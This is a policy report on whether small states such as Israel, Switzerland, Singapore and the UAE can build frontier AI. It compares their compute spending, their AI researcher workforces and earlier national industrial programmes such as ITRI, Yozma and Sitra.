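Israel's largest contribution to frontier AI is in hardware. In 2020 Nvidia paid about $7 billion for Mellanox, an Israeli company whose network equipment let thousands of chips exchange data fast enough to work as one machine. Nvidia's Israeli engineers still develop this equipment, and most large clusters of Nvidia chips depend on it or similar equipment.

The business is now so large that it distorts Israel's economic statistics, because the national accounts credit Israel with goods made in factories abroad if companies manage the production from Israel. *אפקט אנבידיה* (ארץ, 2026) reports that GDP grew at an annual rate of 8 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, but only 4 per cent without this overseas production, which is chiefly Nvidia's. Exports grew at an annual rate of 51.5 per cent. Most of the profit still belongs to Nvidia's shareholders,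 and Nvidia decides who gets the equipment.

AI21 Labs, founded in 2017, came closest to building a frontier model. In August 2021 it released Jurassic-1, which had 178 billion parameters, slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-3. In AI21's own tests the two performed about equally. GPT-3 had come out fourteen months earlier and was still the best public language model a year before Jurassic-1's release. So Israel arguably met the strict test for building frontier AI, though narrowly and briefly.

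AI21 couldn't keep up with the frontier labs. By the end of 2023 it had raised about $336 million in total, while OpenAI spent about fifteen times as much on research compute in 2024 alone. *עברנו חמישה שלבי אבל בשעה* (גלעד, 2026), an interview with two of the founders in the Israeli business newspaper *Globes*, reports that the company changed its business focus four times and laid off 60 per cent of its staff, and that its best-known founder, Amnon Shashua, left. Its newest product has Nvidia's backing. One failure doesn't prove that Israeli companies can't build frontier models, since start-ups fail everywhere, but no other Israeli company has come as close.

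Ilya Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI who grew up in Jerusalem, set up Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. The company raised $2 billion in April 2025, before it had released any product. The Israel Innovation Authority counts this as Israeli fundraising, and it made up about 40 per cent of the country's total for that quarter. Yet the Authority leaves it out when comparing Israel with other technology hubs, which suggests some doubt about how Israeli the company is. Tel Aviv may well be hosting frontier research, but outsiders can't judge that until the company shows what it has made.

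The government's own efforts are small by comparison. Its national AI programme has a budget of about one billion shekels (around $300 million) over several years. In 2025 the Authority chose Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, to build a national supercomputer. The state pays about 160 million shekels towards the machine, whose total cost of about 500 million is a little more than Anthropic spends on computing in a day.

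Israeli officials seem to have concluded that heavy research spending does not buy a place at the frontier. The Israel Innovation Authority's *The State of High Tech 2026* (2026) describes a draft AI strategy based on the idea that "excellence outweighs scale". The strategy favours AI for particular industries; the chips, networks and security products that other AI companies need; and "physical AI" such as robots. It also aims to secure Israel's access to chips and computing power through international partnerships. A national frontier model is not among its priorities.

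A government report in September 2026 ranked Israel third in the world for AI commercialisation, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel ranks third globally in AI business as tech investment surges*. About a third of the nearly $15 billion that Israeli technology companies raised in 2025 went to firms whose core business is AI.

Israel may also start to host more computers. NVIDIA (2026) announced a large programme of data centres there in November, with Crusoe, Highrise AI, Nebius and SDS AI as partners. Globes' *Nvidia to fuel massive AI infrastructure expansion in Israel* (2026) puts the number of processors at 200,000. If each were only as powerful as an H100, they would make up about 1.2 per cent of Stanford HAI's world total. The new chips are probably several times more powerful, but the world's stock has also been more than tripling each year. To host frontier AI, Israel would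 still need a frontier developer to rent the machines.

### Who owns the results

Patents give a rough idea of who owns the results of Israeli research. Foreign companies have owned 38 to 42 per cent of Israeli inventions since 2018, down from 63 per cent in 2000, according to *Research and Development Outputs in Israel* (Leck, 2025), a study for Israel's national research council. The study counts each invention once, even if its owner files for patents in several countries.

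Despite that fall, Leck finds that foreign multinationals' share of Israeli inventions rose from 11 per cent in 2000 to about 28 per cent in 2022, while the share owned by small and medium-sized foreign companies dropped from 52 to 13 per cent. Many of these smaller companies were probably start-ups with Israeli founders that had registered in the United States. Intel led the multinationals in 2018–2022 with 1,014 inventions, followed by Biosense Webster, IBM, Qualcomm and Dell. About half of the multinationals' inventions in 2022 were in computing, and nearly a third were in electronic communications.

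Even 40 per cent is probably too low, because multinationals register some patents to their Israeli subsidiaries. The top two patent applicants with Israeli addresses in 2018–2022 were Biosense's Israeli arm, part of the American company Johnson & Johnson, and Mellanox. Together they applied for patents on 1,079 inventions, compared with 238 for the Technion, Israel's leading technical university.

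Patents are a poor measure of work on large models, which developers mostly protect by keeping their methods and weights secret. For example, The Korea Times' *Korea ranks 3rd globally in key AI models* reports that Luxembourg ranks second in the world in AI patents per person, well ahead of the United States.

Company sales show the same pattern as the patents. Israeli technology companies made a record $84 billion from sales and share listings in 2025, according to the Israel Innovation Authority's *Israeli High-Tech Annual Report Demonstrates Strength* (2026). Most of that came from American companies buying three security firms, including Wiz, which Google bought for about $32 billion. By number, though, other Israeli companies bought 49 per cent of the companies sold. Founders, staff and the tax authorities gain from these sales, and the engineers usually stay where they are, but the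 new owner decides what they work on.

### South Korea's programme

South Korea has a similar research intensity to Israel, but about five times the population and almost three times the research budget. Companies did 80.5 per cent of its research in 2025, a slightly smaller share than in Israel, but unlike in Israel, they are mostly domestic companies spending their own money. Samsung Electronics alone spent about 35 trillion won on research worldwide in 2024, mostly on chips and devices, which is equal to about a quarter of the national total.

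One of these large groups, LG, made four of South Korea's five notable models through its research arm. Even so, South Korea has relatively little private investment in AI and loses more AI specialists than it gains, according to The Korea Times.

The government is trying to bring more developers close to the frontier. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams for its Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project, gave them public support and set them a target of 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. It planned to drop the weaker teams in stages. The teams had to train their models from scratch, and in January 2026 the ministry dropped Naver, the country's largest search company, partly because its model reused a component from Alibaba's Qwen. LG, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage advanced.

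SK Telecom's entry, A.X K1, is the best documented. According to CNAS, it has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion of them for each token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. This mixture-of-experts design makes a large model much cheaper to train and run. SK Telecom trained it on about 10 trillion tokens for around 73 days, starting with 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips and ending with 1,536. The company bought the chips itself. Anyone can download the model and use it commercially.

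These figures allow two independent estimates of the compute. The chips worked for between 1.8 and 2.7 million hours, and an H200 calculates as fast as an H100 but has more memory. At 25 per cent utilisation, that gives 1.6 to 2.4×10^24 operations. Alternatively, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token:

6 × (33×10^9) × (10×10^12) ≈ 2.0×10^24

The two methods give similar results. A.X K1's initial training therefore used about a third as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and about 1/250 as much as Grok 4. At $2 per chip-hour, it would have cost $4 million to $5 million, excluding experiments and staff.

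A.X K1 did well for its price. In SK Telecom's own tests of mathematics and programming, it slightly outperformed DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese open-weight model four months older. DeepSeek-V3.1 was several months behind the best closed models. In January 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked LG's entry, K-EXAONE, seventh among open-weight models. The best Korean models were therefore probably about a year behind the frontier at the start of 2026, which is close to the limit for counting as frontier AI. A company's own results on public tests usually overstate its model's ability, so A.X K1 may have fallen just short.

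It is less clear whether the ministry deserves the credit, because LG had been building large models for years before the project began. The project may contribute most by keeping several teams building their own models when each could download a better Chinese one for free.

### Intensity, scale or type of spending

Research intensity explains very little about which countries produce notable models. China, which spends about the OECD average share of GDP on research, had 30, and Israel, at two and a half times that level, had none on the chart. Within Europe, Germany spends 3.1 per cent of its GDP on research and had none, while France spends 2.2 per cent and had one.

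At first, total research spending looks like a much better predictor of notable models. The United States had one notable model for every $20 billion of research spending, South Korea one for every $21 billion and China, at market exchange rates, one for every $17 billion. At similar rates, Israel would have about two, Switzerland and Taiwan one or two each, and Finland, Singapore and the UAE fewer than one each. A count of zero for any one of these small states would not be surprising.

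The European Union doesn't fit this pattern. It spends some $430 billion a year on research, about 43 per cent as much as the United States at market exchange rates, so it should have had about 21 notable models, but it had one. High total spending isn't enough either. It has to include heavy spending by companies on training large models, and much European research is in cars, medicines and machinery.

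The type of spending is therefore the most plausible explanation, and it fits the contrast between Israel and South Korea. Companies made 87 of the 95 notable models, and universities working alone made one. South Korea has large, domestically controlled companies that can afford to train models for years without profit. In Israel, many of the companies with that much money are subsidiaries whose parents train their models elsewhere.

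The explanation is also close to circular, because it amounts to saying that countries with companies that build large models have more large models. A proper test would measure the mix of spending before the models appeared, and in many more countries. The comparison also depends heavily on a few decisions. If LG's managers had chosen not to build language models, South Korea would have had one notable model, the same as Canada, and its figure of $21 billion per model would have been $104 billion. Israel and South Korea also differ in population, language and distance from American companies and investors, and a comparison of two countries can't show which of these differences matters.

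Israel's history is a slightly better test. Its research intensity rose from 4.2 per cent in 2014 to 6.8 per cent in 2024, and midway through that rise an Israeli start-up could still match GPT-3. At the slower growth rate for training costs, 2.4 times a year, a frontier training run became about eighty times more expensive between 2021 and 2026, an increase that no country could match in its research spending.

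## Can small states recruit and keep frontier researchers?

Frontier developers need people as well as money, and Switzerland and Singapore have more AI researchers per head than the United States.

### How many researchers they have

The usual figures on AI specialists come from Stanford HAI's AI Index, which used data from Zeki, a company that tracks them. Zeki counts people with publicly visible AI work, such as a paper, dataset or model, and does not cover China. In 2025 it counted 110.5 such people per 100,000 inhabitants in Switzerland, 109.5 in Singapore and 64.8 in the United States.

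Stanford HAI also charts each country's net flow (arrivals minus departures) as a monthly average over a year. Multiplying these averages by twelve gives a whole number for every country, so the averages are almost certainly based on counts of individual people. The last column below shows the yearly totals.

| Country | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Per 100,000 people | Net flow, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
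| Switzerland | 9,980 | 110 | +3 |
| Singapore | 6,610 | 110 | −31 |
| Israel | 5,190 | 52 | −23 |
| Finland | 4,380 | 78 | −13 |
| UAE | 3,090 | 28 | +31 |
| United States | 220,520 | 65 | +312 |

Together the five small states have 29,250 of these researchers, fewer than the United Kingdom alone. Most have probably never worked on a large language model. Health care and bioinformatics are among the most common specialisms in the data, where a scientist at Roche who publishes on machine learning for drug discovery counts the same as someone who trains Claude.

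Singapore and Switzerland also do well on a narrower measure. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) reproduces The Economist's count of first authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, by the country where they work. In 2025 China had 2,152, the United States 1,810, Singapore 157 and Switzerland 129. Per head, Singapore had about five times as many as the United States, and Switzerland nearly three times as many. Israel was in the top ten in 2016 but not in 2025.

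Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers moving to the United States has dropped 89 per cent since 2017, and 80 per cent in the last year alone. But these figures measure net flow, so the drop could reflect more departures as well as fewer arrivals. America's net gain fell from a peak of about 3,900 people a year in 2022 to 312 in 2025, which was still the largest of any country in the data. The five small states don't seem to have benefited, since together they had a net loss of 33. The fall may be part of a wider slowdown. BCG's *Top Talent Tracker* (2026), which covers people with PhDs in all fields, found 19 per cent fewer international moves this year, with English-speaking countries losing ground to continental Europe.

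The UAE looks much stronger in data from LinkedIn, which the AI Index also uses. The share of LinkedIn members in the UAE with AI skills rose 121 per cent between 2019 and 2025, the fastest growth of any country in the sample. Stanford HAI puts the country's net inflow in 2025 at 4.40 AI specialists per 10,000 members, second only to Luxembourg, although another chart in the same chapter gives 6.52. The inflow was also high the previous year, at 4.1, according to Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia & UAE surge ahead in global AI talent race*.

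LinkedIn has about 9 million members in the UAE, so the lower rate implies a gain of roughly 4,000 people, more than a hundred times Zeki's 31. Different definitions probably explain most of the gap. LinkedIn includes people who apply AI at banks, airlines and ministries, while Zeki looks for people who have published or built something. The UAE is attracting many people who can use AI but few who have advanced it. Israel has the highest concentration of AI talent on LinkedIn, at 2.1 per cent of members, but more of these people left than arrived in 2025.

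### What small states offer

Abu Dhabi relies on the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which it founded in 2019, to recruit researchers. The university hires most of its professors from abroad. In 2021 its provost told The National that it was inviting leading scholars to be visiting or affiliated professors (*MBZUAI provost lays out plan to compete with top tier universities*, 2021), and it still does this. In August 2026 it had 140 faculty, 24 of whom had joined since January. Of these, 13 took residential posts and 11 were affiliated, adjunct or visiting staff (MBZUAI, 2026).

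The most senior newcomers were the least likely to move. Seven of the eleven part-timers are full professors, including Anil Jain, an authority on fingerprint and face recognition who keeps his chair at Michigan State University. Only four of the thirteen residents are full professors, one of them in journalism. Four of the residents are computational biologists, and only one, Artem Shelmanov, works mainly on language models.

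MBZUAI's job advertisement, *Artificial Intelligence in Action*, offers pay in line with leading universities, help with relocation and access to high-performance computing. The university also helps families settle in Abu Dhabi and sends Emirati scholars to leading institutions abroad for two-year postdocs. CSRankings, which ranks computer science departments by their publications, puts MBZUAI tenth in the world across AI and related fields. CSRankings lists each professor at only one university, so the part-time appointments shouldn't inflate its rank much. But university pay is far below what frontier developers offer.

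Singapore relies more on visas. Its Overseas Networks & Expertise Pass, which began in January 2023, lasts five years and lets its holder work for several employers at once, while an ordinary Employment Pass ties its holder to one. Applicants qualify with a salary of at least S$30,000 a month (about US$23,000) or outstanding achievements in fields such as research. The national programme AI Singapore also offers visiting professorships, which let foreign scientists keep their posts at home while they work with a Singaporean group. The effect of these measures on AI is hard to judge, because the pass is equally open to bankers and the two sets of data conflict on whether Singapore gained or lost AI specialists in 2025.

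Switzerland depends on its two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and on the companies that hire their graduates. Anthropic advertised research jobs in Zurich at 280,000 to 680,000 francs a year (up to roughly $850,000), according to The Local's *American firm offers huge wages to recruit Zurich-based AI specialists* (2026). Even the bottom of that range is close to the most that an ETH professor can earn. In the same article, the Swiss economist Michael Siegenthaler describes "a veritable bidding war" for the people who develop AI models.

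Swiss universities are losing the competition for AI researchers. Andreas Krause, who heads the ETH AI Center, says that a large share of its graduates go to big technology companies (Netzwoche, *Big Tech buhlt um die besten KI-Talente der Schweiz*, 2026). The companies recruit through internships, mentoring and student clubs. Google gave the centre 500,000 francs in 2026, which is less than the top of Anthropic's pay range for one researcher.

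### Foreign laboratories in Zurich, Singapore and Tel Aviv

Google has had engineers in Zurich since 2004 and now employs about 5,000 people there, some of them in its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Its rivals have built offices in the city largely by hiring from it. OpenAI opened in Zurich in late 2024 with three DeepMind researchers, Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, who specialised in models that handle images and sound as well as text. Anthropic followed in February 2025 and hired Neil Houlsby from DeepMind to lead its office. Apple reportedly staffed a laboratory in the city with Google specialists.

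Beyer, Kolesnikov and Zhai, who set up OpenAI's Zurich office, left after about half a year. Meta hired all three in June 2025, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025). The Decoder's *Meta hires two more leading OpenAI researchers for its superalignment team* notes that Beyer said he would stay in Zurich and denied having received a $100 million signing bonus. Switzerland therefore kept at least one of the three researchers and possibly all of them. They had worked for three American companies in less than a year.

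Anthropic's Zurich office is small but growing, and it is enough for Switzerland to count as a host of frontier AI. About 20 people say on LinkedIn that they develop AI for Anthropic in Zurich, and roughly half of them joined in the past six months, according to Netzwoche's *Anthropic mietet Büros für rund 150 Arbeitsplätze in Zürich* (2025, updated November 2026). Anthropic has rented space for about 150 people, which should be ready in the first half of 2027. The office develops large language models and the infrastructure behind them, with a focus on images and other non-text data, according to Greater Zurich Area's *Anthropic appoints leading AI researcher Neil Houlsby to lead their Zurich office*.

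Other offices are harder to classify. Digital Watch's *Project Prometheus opens Zurich office* reports that Swiss journalists couldn't find out what Jeff Bezos's AI company, which started with $6.2 billion in funding, plans to do in Zurich.

Singapore has fewer research teams. Google DeepMind opened a laboratory there in November 2025, where researchers led by the Singaporean scientist Yi Tay work on reasoning in Google's Gemini models. This too counts as hosting, though the team is much smaller than Google's operation in Zurich. OpenAI chose Singapore for an office in 2024, but mainly as a base for regional sales and partnerships.

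Google and Nvidia are the main foreign employers of AI researchers in Israel, where Nvidia has about 5,000 staff. Safe Superintelligence also has an office in Tel Aviv. Google's Israeli researchers devised speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a large one checks it. The method makes inference much faster, and developers around the world now use it.

War and political conflict have made it harder for Israel to keep people. The Israel Innovation Authority counted about 8,300 technology workers who left for a year or more between October 2023 and July 2024, or 2.1 per cent of the industry's workforce. At that rate, about 110 of Israel's AI authors and inventors would have left. Zeki's figure for 2025, a net loss of 23, covers a later period, but it suggests that returning Israelis and new arrivals now replace most of those who leave. The loss could still be serious if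 the people who leave are more experienced than those who arrive.

### Would a few hundred people be enough?

The early history of the leading developers suggests that small states might have enough AI researchers to staff a frontier AI company. OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023, a month before it released GPT-4, according to The Information. Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 employees that year while releasing models that competed with OpenAI's. These totals include lawyers, managers and sales staff. More recently, MiniMax had about 385 employees when it applied to list its shares. Three hundred people would equal 3 per cent of Switzerland's AI authors and inventors, or 10 per cent of the UAE's.

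But The Information's figures also include the Canadian developer Cohere, which had 275 employees, nearly as many as Anthropic. It had raised $435 million, about a sixteenth of Anthropic's $7 billion, and its models have trailed the leading ones. This doesn't prove that lack of money explains the gap, since investors may have given Anthropic more because they thought its researchers were better. Still, a good team with little compute can't test many ideas, and researchers who want to work on the largest models have reason to leave.

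Staying close to the frontier requires $1.6 billion to $3.6 billion of compute a year, or about $5 million to $12 million per person for a team of 300. Paying all 300 Anthropic's top Zurich salary would cost about $255 million a year, 7 to 16 per cent of the compute cost. A rich small state could match the salaries fairly easily, but many of the people it hired would have little to do if it didn't also buy the compute.

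A small state could not easily match the offers made to the most sought-after researchers. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some of them up to $300 million over four years (The Decoder). That is about the budget of Israel's entire national AI programme. Even very high pay doesn't hold people for long. Luke Metz left the start-up Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI early in 2026 and had moved to Meta by August (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). A few weeks later, Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch, another prominent researcher, had delayed leaving only until Meta launched its new models.

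However, a follower may not need star researchers. MiniMax spends roughly $170,000 a year per employee, and it trains models that compete with other strong open-weight ones. Chinese salaries are lower than Swiss or Israeli ones, and MiniMax can recruit from a huge pool of engineers who would rather stay in China. A small state's pool is much smaller, but it has a similar advantage with people who want to stay for family or other personal reasons. Beyer's decision suggests that some frontier researchers would rather change employers several times than move to another city.

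### Living in a country and working for it

A state trying to build frontier AI has kept a researcher only if that person works for a domestically controlled company, university or public body that chooses the work and keeps the results. Someone at Anthropic's Zurich office lives in Switzerland and pays Swiss taxes, but Anthropic decides which model they improve. The national figures from Zeki and LinkedIn don't separate domestic from foreign employers, so Switzerland's density includes Google's researchers. If foreign companies employed a third of the Swiss total, which is only a guess, about 74 per 100,000 would remain, still more than in the United States.

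Control can also pass abroad in a sale, as it did when the American chip company AMD bought Finland's Silo AI in 2024. The UAE is in a better position because its government funds the university MBZUAI, which trains its own models, and can set priorities for the people who work there. But the professors who also have jobs elsewhere can stop coming at any time.

Switzerland's best chance of having its researchers work for Swiss-controlled companies is probably for some of those at Google, Anthropic and Meta to leave and start their own in Zurich. These founders would know how frontier developers work, which a university can't easily teach, but they would need investors, and Swiss AI start-ups have had trouble finding them. A December 2023 study cited by Swissinfo found that median investment in AI start-ups was lower in Switzerland than in almost any other country, and that Israeli AI start-ups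 had attracted ten times as much money.

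## What can a small government coordinate better than a large one?

Small states can't outspend the leading developers and struggle to keep control of the researchers they attract, so their remaining advantage may be how quickly they can coordinate. In a country of six million people, the energy minister, the head of the grid company and the university rectors probably know one another and can settle in a few meetings what a large country might argue over for years. Political scientists have studied this advantage since the 1980s, mostly in industries that developed long before language models.

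### Why a small country might move faster

In *Small States in World Markets* (1985), Katzenstein tried to explain how seven small European democracies, including Switzerland and Sweden, had become about as rich as the United States. They traded too much to shut out foreign goods and lacked the resources to impose sweeping changes on their industries. So they kept their markets open, compensated the people who lost out, and adjusted industry gradually. Governments, employers and unions agreed on these policies through informal bargains that covered several issues at once, an arrangement Katzenstein calls democratic corporatism.

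Katzenstein (2003), in *Small States and Small States Revisited*, argues that small size mattered mainly because it made people feel vulnerable. Small countries that had bitter class conflict between the world wars became cooperative after 1945, once their leaders had learned how much they could lose. Small size also has a practical benefit, since a host in the capital can invite all the important politicians to one party.

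The evidence for this theory is mostly about sharing the costs of change. Small European states did better than large ones on 42 of 48 indicators that Katzenstein cites, but many of these measure jobs, equality or welfare, and the large states led on GDP per head and on growth from 1960 to 1990. The original study left out Finland and the small Asian states. Katzenstein concedes to critics that including more countries would have supported stronger causal conclusions.

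The theory explains gradual adjustment better than a leap into a new industry. To explain such leaps, Breznitz's *Innovation and the state*, a 2005 thesis on the information technology industries of Israel, Taiwan and Ireland, examines four government decisions: whether public laboratories or private firms would lead research, how to finance it, whether to build up large local companies, and how to connect local firms with foreign customers and investors. The three countries chose differently, and all succeeded. In *État et innovation industrielle*, a review of the later book, Mayneris (2008) accepts that there is no single model but complains that Breznitz leaves crucial questions about industrial policy open.

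Ornston (2015), in *Small States and Cities*, explains that close-knit countries can act quickly because reformers can persuade people they already know, compensate those who lose out, and coordinate what companies and ministries do. In the 1980s Nokia's chief executive, Kari Kairamo, used an informal discussion club to win over Finnish industrialists, politicians and journalists to new technology policies. In the 1990s Finnish unions accepted higher research subsidies, which did not benefit them directly, on the understanding that these were an alternative to harsher labour reforms.

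The same networks can lead a whole country into a mistake. Ornston's examples are Ireland's rush into housing and Iceland's into banking, both of which ended in financial crisis. *The corporatist model and its value* (2013) raises the question of whether Katzenstein's argument needs revising after Iceland's crash. Not every small country has such networks. Ornston considers Switzerland too divided by language, region and industry to have them, although Katzenstein treated it as a success.

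### Four industries before AI

Sabel and Saxenian (2017) trace Finland's path into mobile phones to the years before 1970, when the country had a decentralised telephone network and enterprising makers of radio telephones. The state's most unusual contribution was Sitra, a fund it set up in 1968 with an endowment equivalent to €145 million. *Mission critical* (Breznitz, Ornston and Samford, 2018) describes how Sitra pioneered research grants in the 1970s, often for electronics firms that leading industrialists ignored, and moved into venture capital in the 1980s. Larger agencies then expanded both schemes. In 1981 the Nordic telephone authorities opened a shared mobile network, through which Nokia gained customers in several countries.

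The share of high technology in Finland's exports rose from 4.7 per cent in 1985 to 26.8 per cent in 2000. At their peak, Nokia's phones and related equipment made up a fifth of all exports, according to nordics.info's *The Unbearable Riskiness of Concentration*. After Apple launched the iPhone in 2007, Nokia's phone business collapsed, Finland's current account went from a surplus of nearly 7 per cent of GDP into deficit, and the economy stagnated for more than a decade. The article attributes this about equally to the dependence on Nokia and to austerity during the euro crisis.

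Taiwan had about 16 million people in 1973, too many to count as a small state here, but it is the example other governments most want to copy. That year its economics ministry merged three laboratories into the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), which had 400 staff and a budget of NT$210 million, about $5.5 million at the time. According to Asterisk's *The Institute Behind Taiwan’s Chip Dominance*, the ministry then spent $10 million to license chip technology from the American company RCA.

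The technology was obsolete but proven. As part of the deal, RCA trained 37 engineers in purchasing and accounting as well as manufacturing, according to the National Academies' *Taiwan’s Industrial Technology Research Institute*. RCA had guaranteed that at least 17 per cent of the chips from ITRI's demonstration plant would work, and the engineers achieved 70 to 80 per cent. Private investors still thought the business too risky, so in 1980 the government created a company, UMC, and took 44 per cent of it. ITRI supplied equipment and 31 staff and found the first customer, a Taiwanese watchmaker.

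TSMC followed in 1987 with $48 million in start-up funding, of which a state fund provided 48.3 per cent and the Dutch company Philips 27.5 per cent, according to TechInsights. The government pressed local companies to provide the rest. Two more rounds in 1988 brought the total to $282 million. Morris Chang, its founder, chose to make chips that other companies had designed, partly because Taiwan owned few patents and most patent disputes were about circuit designs. That choice eventually made TSMC the chokepoint it is now. Chang also led ITRI until 1994 (dates from SEMI's *Oral History Interview Morris Chang*), so for seven years one person headed both a public laboratory and the most important company to come out of it. Many governments would forbid that as a conflict of interest.

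Israel's government launched Yozma in 1993 with $100 million to develop venture capital, after Inbal, an earlier programme that insured venture funds against losses, had failed. According to the OECD's *Benchmarking government support for venture capital*, Yozma invested in ten private funds, each of which had to bring together new Israeli fund managers, a foreign venture capital firm and a local financial institution. The private partners could later buy out the state's share on favourable terms.

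Avnimelech and Teubal (2006) report that the Yozma funds raised $256 million between 1993 and 1997. Other Israeli venture funds organised as limited partnerships raised $27 million in 1992, $3.7 billion in 2000 and, after the dot-com crash, $52 million in 2002. It is hard to know how much of the boom to credit to Yozma, because American technology shares were rising fast and immigrants from the former Soviet Union had brought Israel many engineers. Avnimelech and Teubal also stress, in *Targeting venture capital*, that Israel already had strong research and technology firms when Yozma began.

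Singapore's Economic Development Board recruited foreign manufacturers directly, offering them tax holidays, ready-built factories and a single office to deal with. Texas Instruments and National Semiconductor began assembling chips there in the late 1960s, and the disk-drive maker Seagate arrived in the early 1980s. By the end of that decade Singapore made about half of the world's hard disk drives. The main cost was forgone tax revenue, for which there is no reliable total. Manufacturers later moved much of the assembly to Thailand, Malaysia and China, where wages were lower.

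Singapore also tried an approach similar to Taiwan's. In 1987, a state-owned group and American partners founded Chartered Semiconductor, which became a contract chipmaker like TSMC. It lost money in many years, and an Abu Dhabi state investment company bought it in 2009 for $1.8 billion. Singapore's and Taiwan's governments were both decisive, so decisiveness can't explain why TSMC succeeded and Chartered did not.

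### How the coordination worked, and where it broke

All four stories begin with someone who could act without asking many others, though that person was not always powerful. *The Revolutionary Power of Peripheral Agencies* (Breznitz and Ornston, 2013) finds that the boldest policies in Finland and Israel came from agencies with little money or prestige, which could experiment because few people were watching. ITRI was similar. Its budget was about a tenth of that of Taiwan's military research institute, and its chip projects never cost more than $5 million a year. Singapore, with its powerful central board, better fits the popular image of a small state. Taiwan's planners also had an advantage that democracies lack, because one party monopolised power there until about 1990.

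Next, the agency moved money and people quickly, in amounts the country could afford to lose. Israel could replace Inbal with Yozma within a few years because neither was very expensive. The money usually went into a niche in someone else's supply chain, such as watch chips, disk-drive assembly or start-ups that American companies might buy. Finally, a foreign partner provided technology, customers or both. RCA and Philips did this for Taiwan, American investors for Israel, and the multinationals for Singapore.

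Nokia is the exception because it sold a complete product under its own name to consumers around the world. It also suffered the worst collapse, when American companies changed what people expected a phone to do. A national frontier model would be more like Nokia's phones than TSMC's chips.

Several of the arrangements broke down because they succeeded. After Finland's technology boom, parliament took over supervision of Sitra, which turned to less experimental work. In 1990 ITRI planned to develop more advanced chips, and UMC's chairman objected that the institute was competing unfairly with the companies it had created. Three years later the ministry cancelled ITRI's guaranteed budget. *The Politics of Partial Success*, also by Breznitz and Ornston, argues that small experimental agencies are less likely to succeed once innovation becomes politically prominent. AI is among the most prominent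 technologies, so a government would find it hard to run a low-profile AI agency today.

These cases also make coordination look better than it is, because people seldom write histories of national programmes that failed. Breznitz, Ornston and Samford chose only agencies with a reputation for success. Even so, they report that ITRI had several expensive failures for every famous success. Taiwan made biotechnology a priority in 1982, and thirty years later the spending had produced little.

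### Do these conditions hold for frontier models?

The cost of entry has changed most. The table converts earlier sums into today's money using American consumer prices.

| Project | Cost at the time | In 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| ITRI's licence from RCA, mid-1970s | $10 million | about $60 million |
| Yozma, 1993 | $100 million | about $230 million |
| TSMC's first two years of funding, public and private | $282 million | about $800 million |
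| Computing power to stay within a year of the AI frontier, 2026 | $1.6–3.6 billion a year | the same |

Even TSMC's whole start-up funding would pay for only three to six months of the computing a country needs to stay within a year of the AI frontier, and the shortfall would grow quickly as the leaders' costs rise. Israel is using the Yozma approach again. By January 2026 it had put about $450 million into venture funds, which it expects to help raise more than $2 billion in total (Israel Innovation Authority's *Yozma Fund Deploys USD 450M to Strengthen Israeli Venture Capital Funds* (2026)). That total could start many companies, but it would cover only about seven to fifteen months of computing if a single company spent it all on a frontier model.

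Chip factories became far more expensive after 1987, and TSMC kept up by reinvesting what it earned. It could do this because customers would pay for old technology. UMC profited from watch chips that were years behind the best, and learned to make better ones as it went. A developer of language models can't easily do the same, because its early models would have to compete with better open-weight models that cost nothing.

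The home market also gives a domestic AI developer little protection from foreign competition. UMC's first market was a local watchmaker and Nokia's was a Nordic network, but a model from San Francisco is available in Helsinki or Singapore on the day of its release, usually with good support for the local language. A small government could reserve its contracts for a domestic model or block foreign models, but its schools and companies would then be using worse tools than their competitors abroad.

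The foreign partner is hard to replace too. An open-weight model resembles RCA's licence and is free, but it does not come with a year's training in the developer's offices. ITRI's engineers learned how a chip company worked, while someone who fine-tunes Kimi learns only a little about how Moonshot AI built it. A small state could gain more by hiring people who have left frontier laboratories. They would bring know-how but would still need chips, and American officials decide who may buy the best ones.

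The two conditions that hold are the ones the government controls. The UAE has a single centre of decision-making, and Singapore comes close. Both can move a few hundred million dollars within a year, enough for a laboratory, a visa scheme or a national computer. Niches also remain, though mostly in the supply chain around frontier models, such as the network equipment of Israel's Mellanox.

### What speed is worth

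The lag formula used earlier gives a rough comparison of speed and money. Each month between a government's decision and a finished model adds about a month to the lag behind the leaders, while doubling the budget shortens the lag by only about four months. A government that cut a year from its tenders, permits and building work would therefore shorten its lag by as much as one that raised its budget seven- to tenfold, but it could make that cut only once.

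A small government can save the most time on land and permits, because it can bring the planning, environmental and energy authorities together and give a company one answer. The record size for a data centre has been growing 3.3-fold a year, so a site that opens a year sooner is 3.3 times as large relative to the record. But large countries contain small governments too, and Ornston's main argument is that cities can have the same close networks as small states, although they have weaker tax and regulatory powers. For a developer choosing a site, Singapore's main competitor may be Memphis, where xAI says it got its first Colossus cluster running in 122 days.

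Electricity is harder to coordinate, because ministers can move a data centre to the front of the queue for a grid connection but can't quickly enlarge a small grid. A one-gigawatt site of the kind described earlier would draw about 0.8 gigawatts on average, which is roughly an eighth of Singapore's electricity use, a twelfth of Finland's and less than 2 per cent of Texas's.

A small state can also buy AI for the whole country through one contract covering hospitals, schools and ministries. This can get useful AI to people sooner, and it gives a developer a reason to open an office there. But the state gains little bargaining power. A $20 monthly subscription for every resident of Singapore would total $1.4 billion a year, about 3 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue by May 2026.

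Opening public data may be the best use of fast coordination, because no foreign company can supply the data. One parliament can open court rulings, archives or, with safeguards, health records, and one agency can put them in a usable form. These records are valuable for fine-tuning models and for testing how well they handle local law or language. They would add little to initial training, for which even SK Telecom's fairly cheap model used about 10 trillion tokens. Once the records are public, the leading developers can use them as well.

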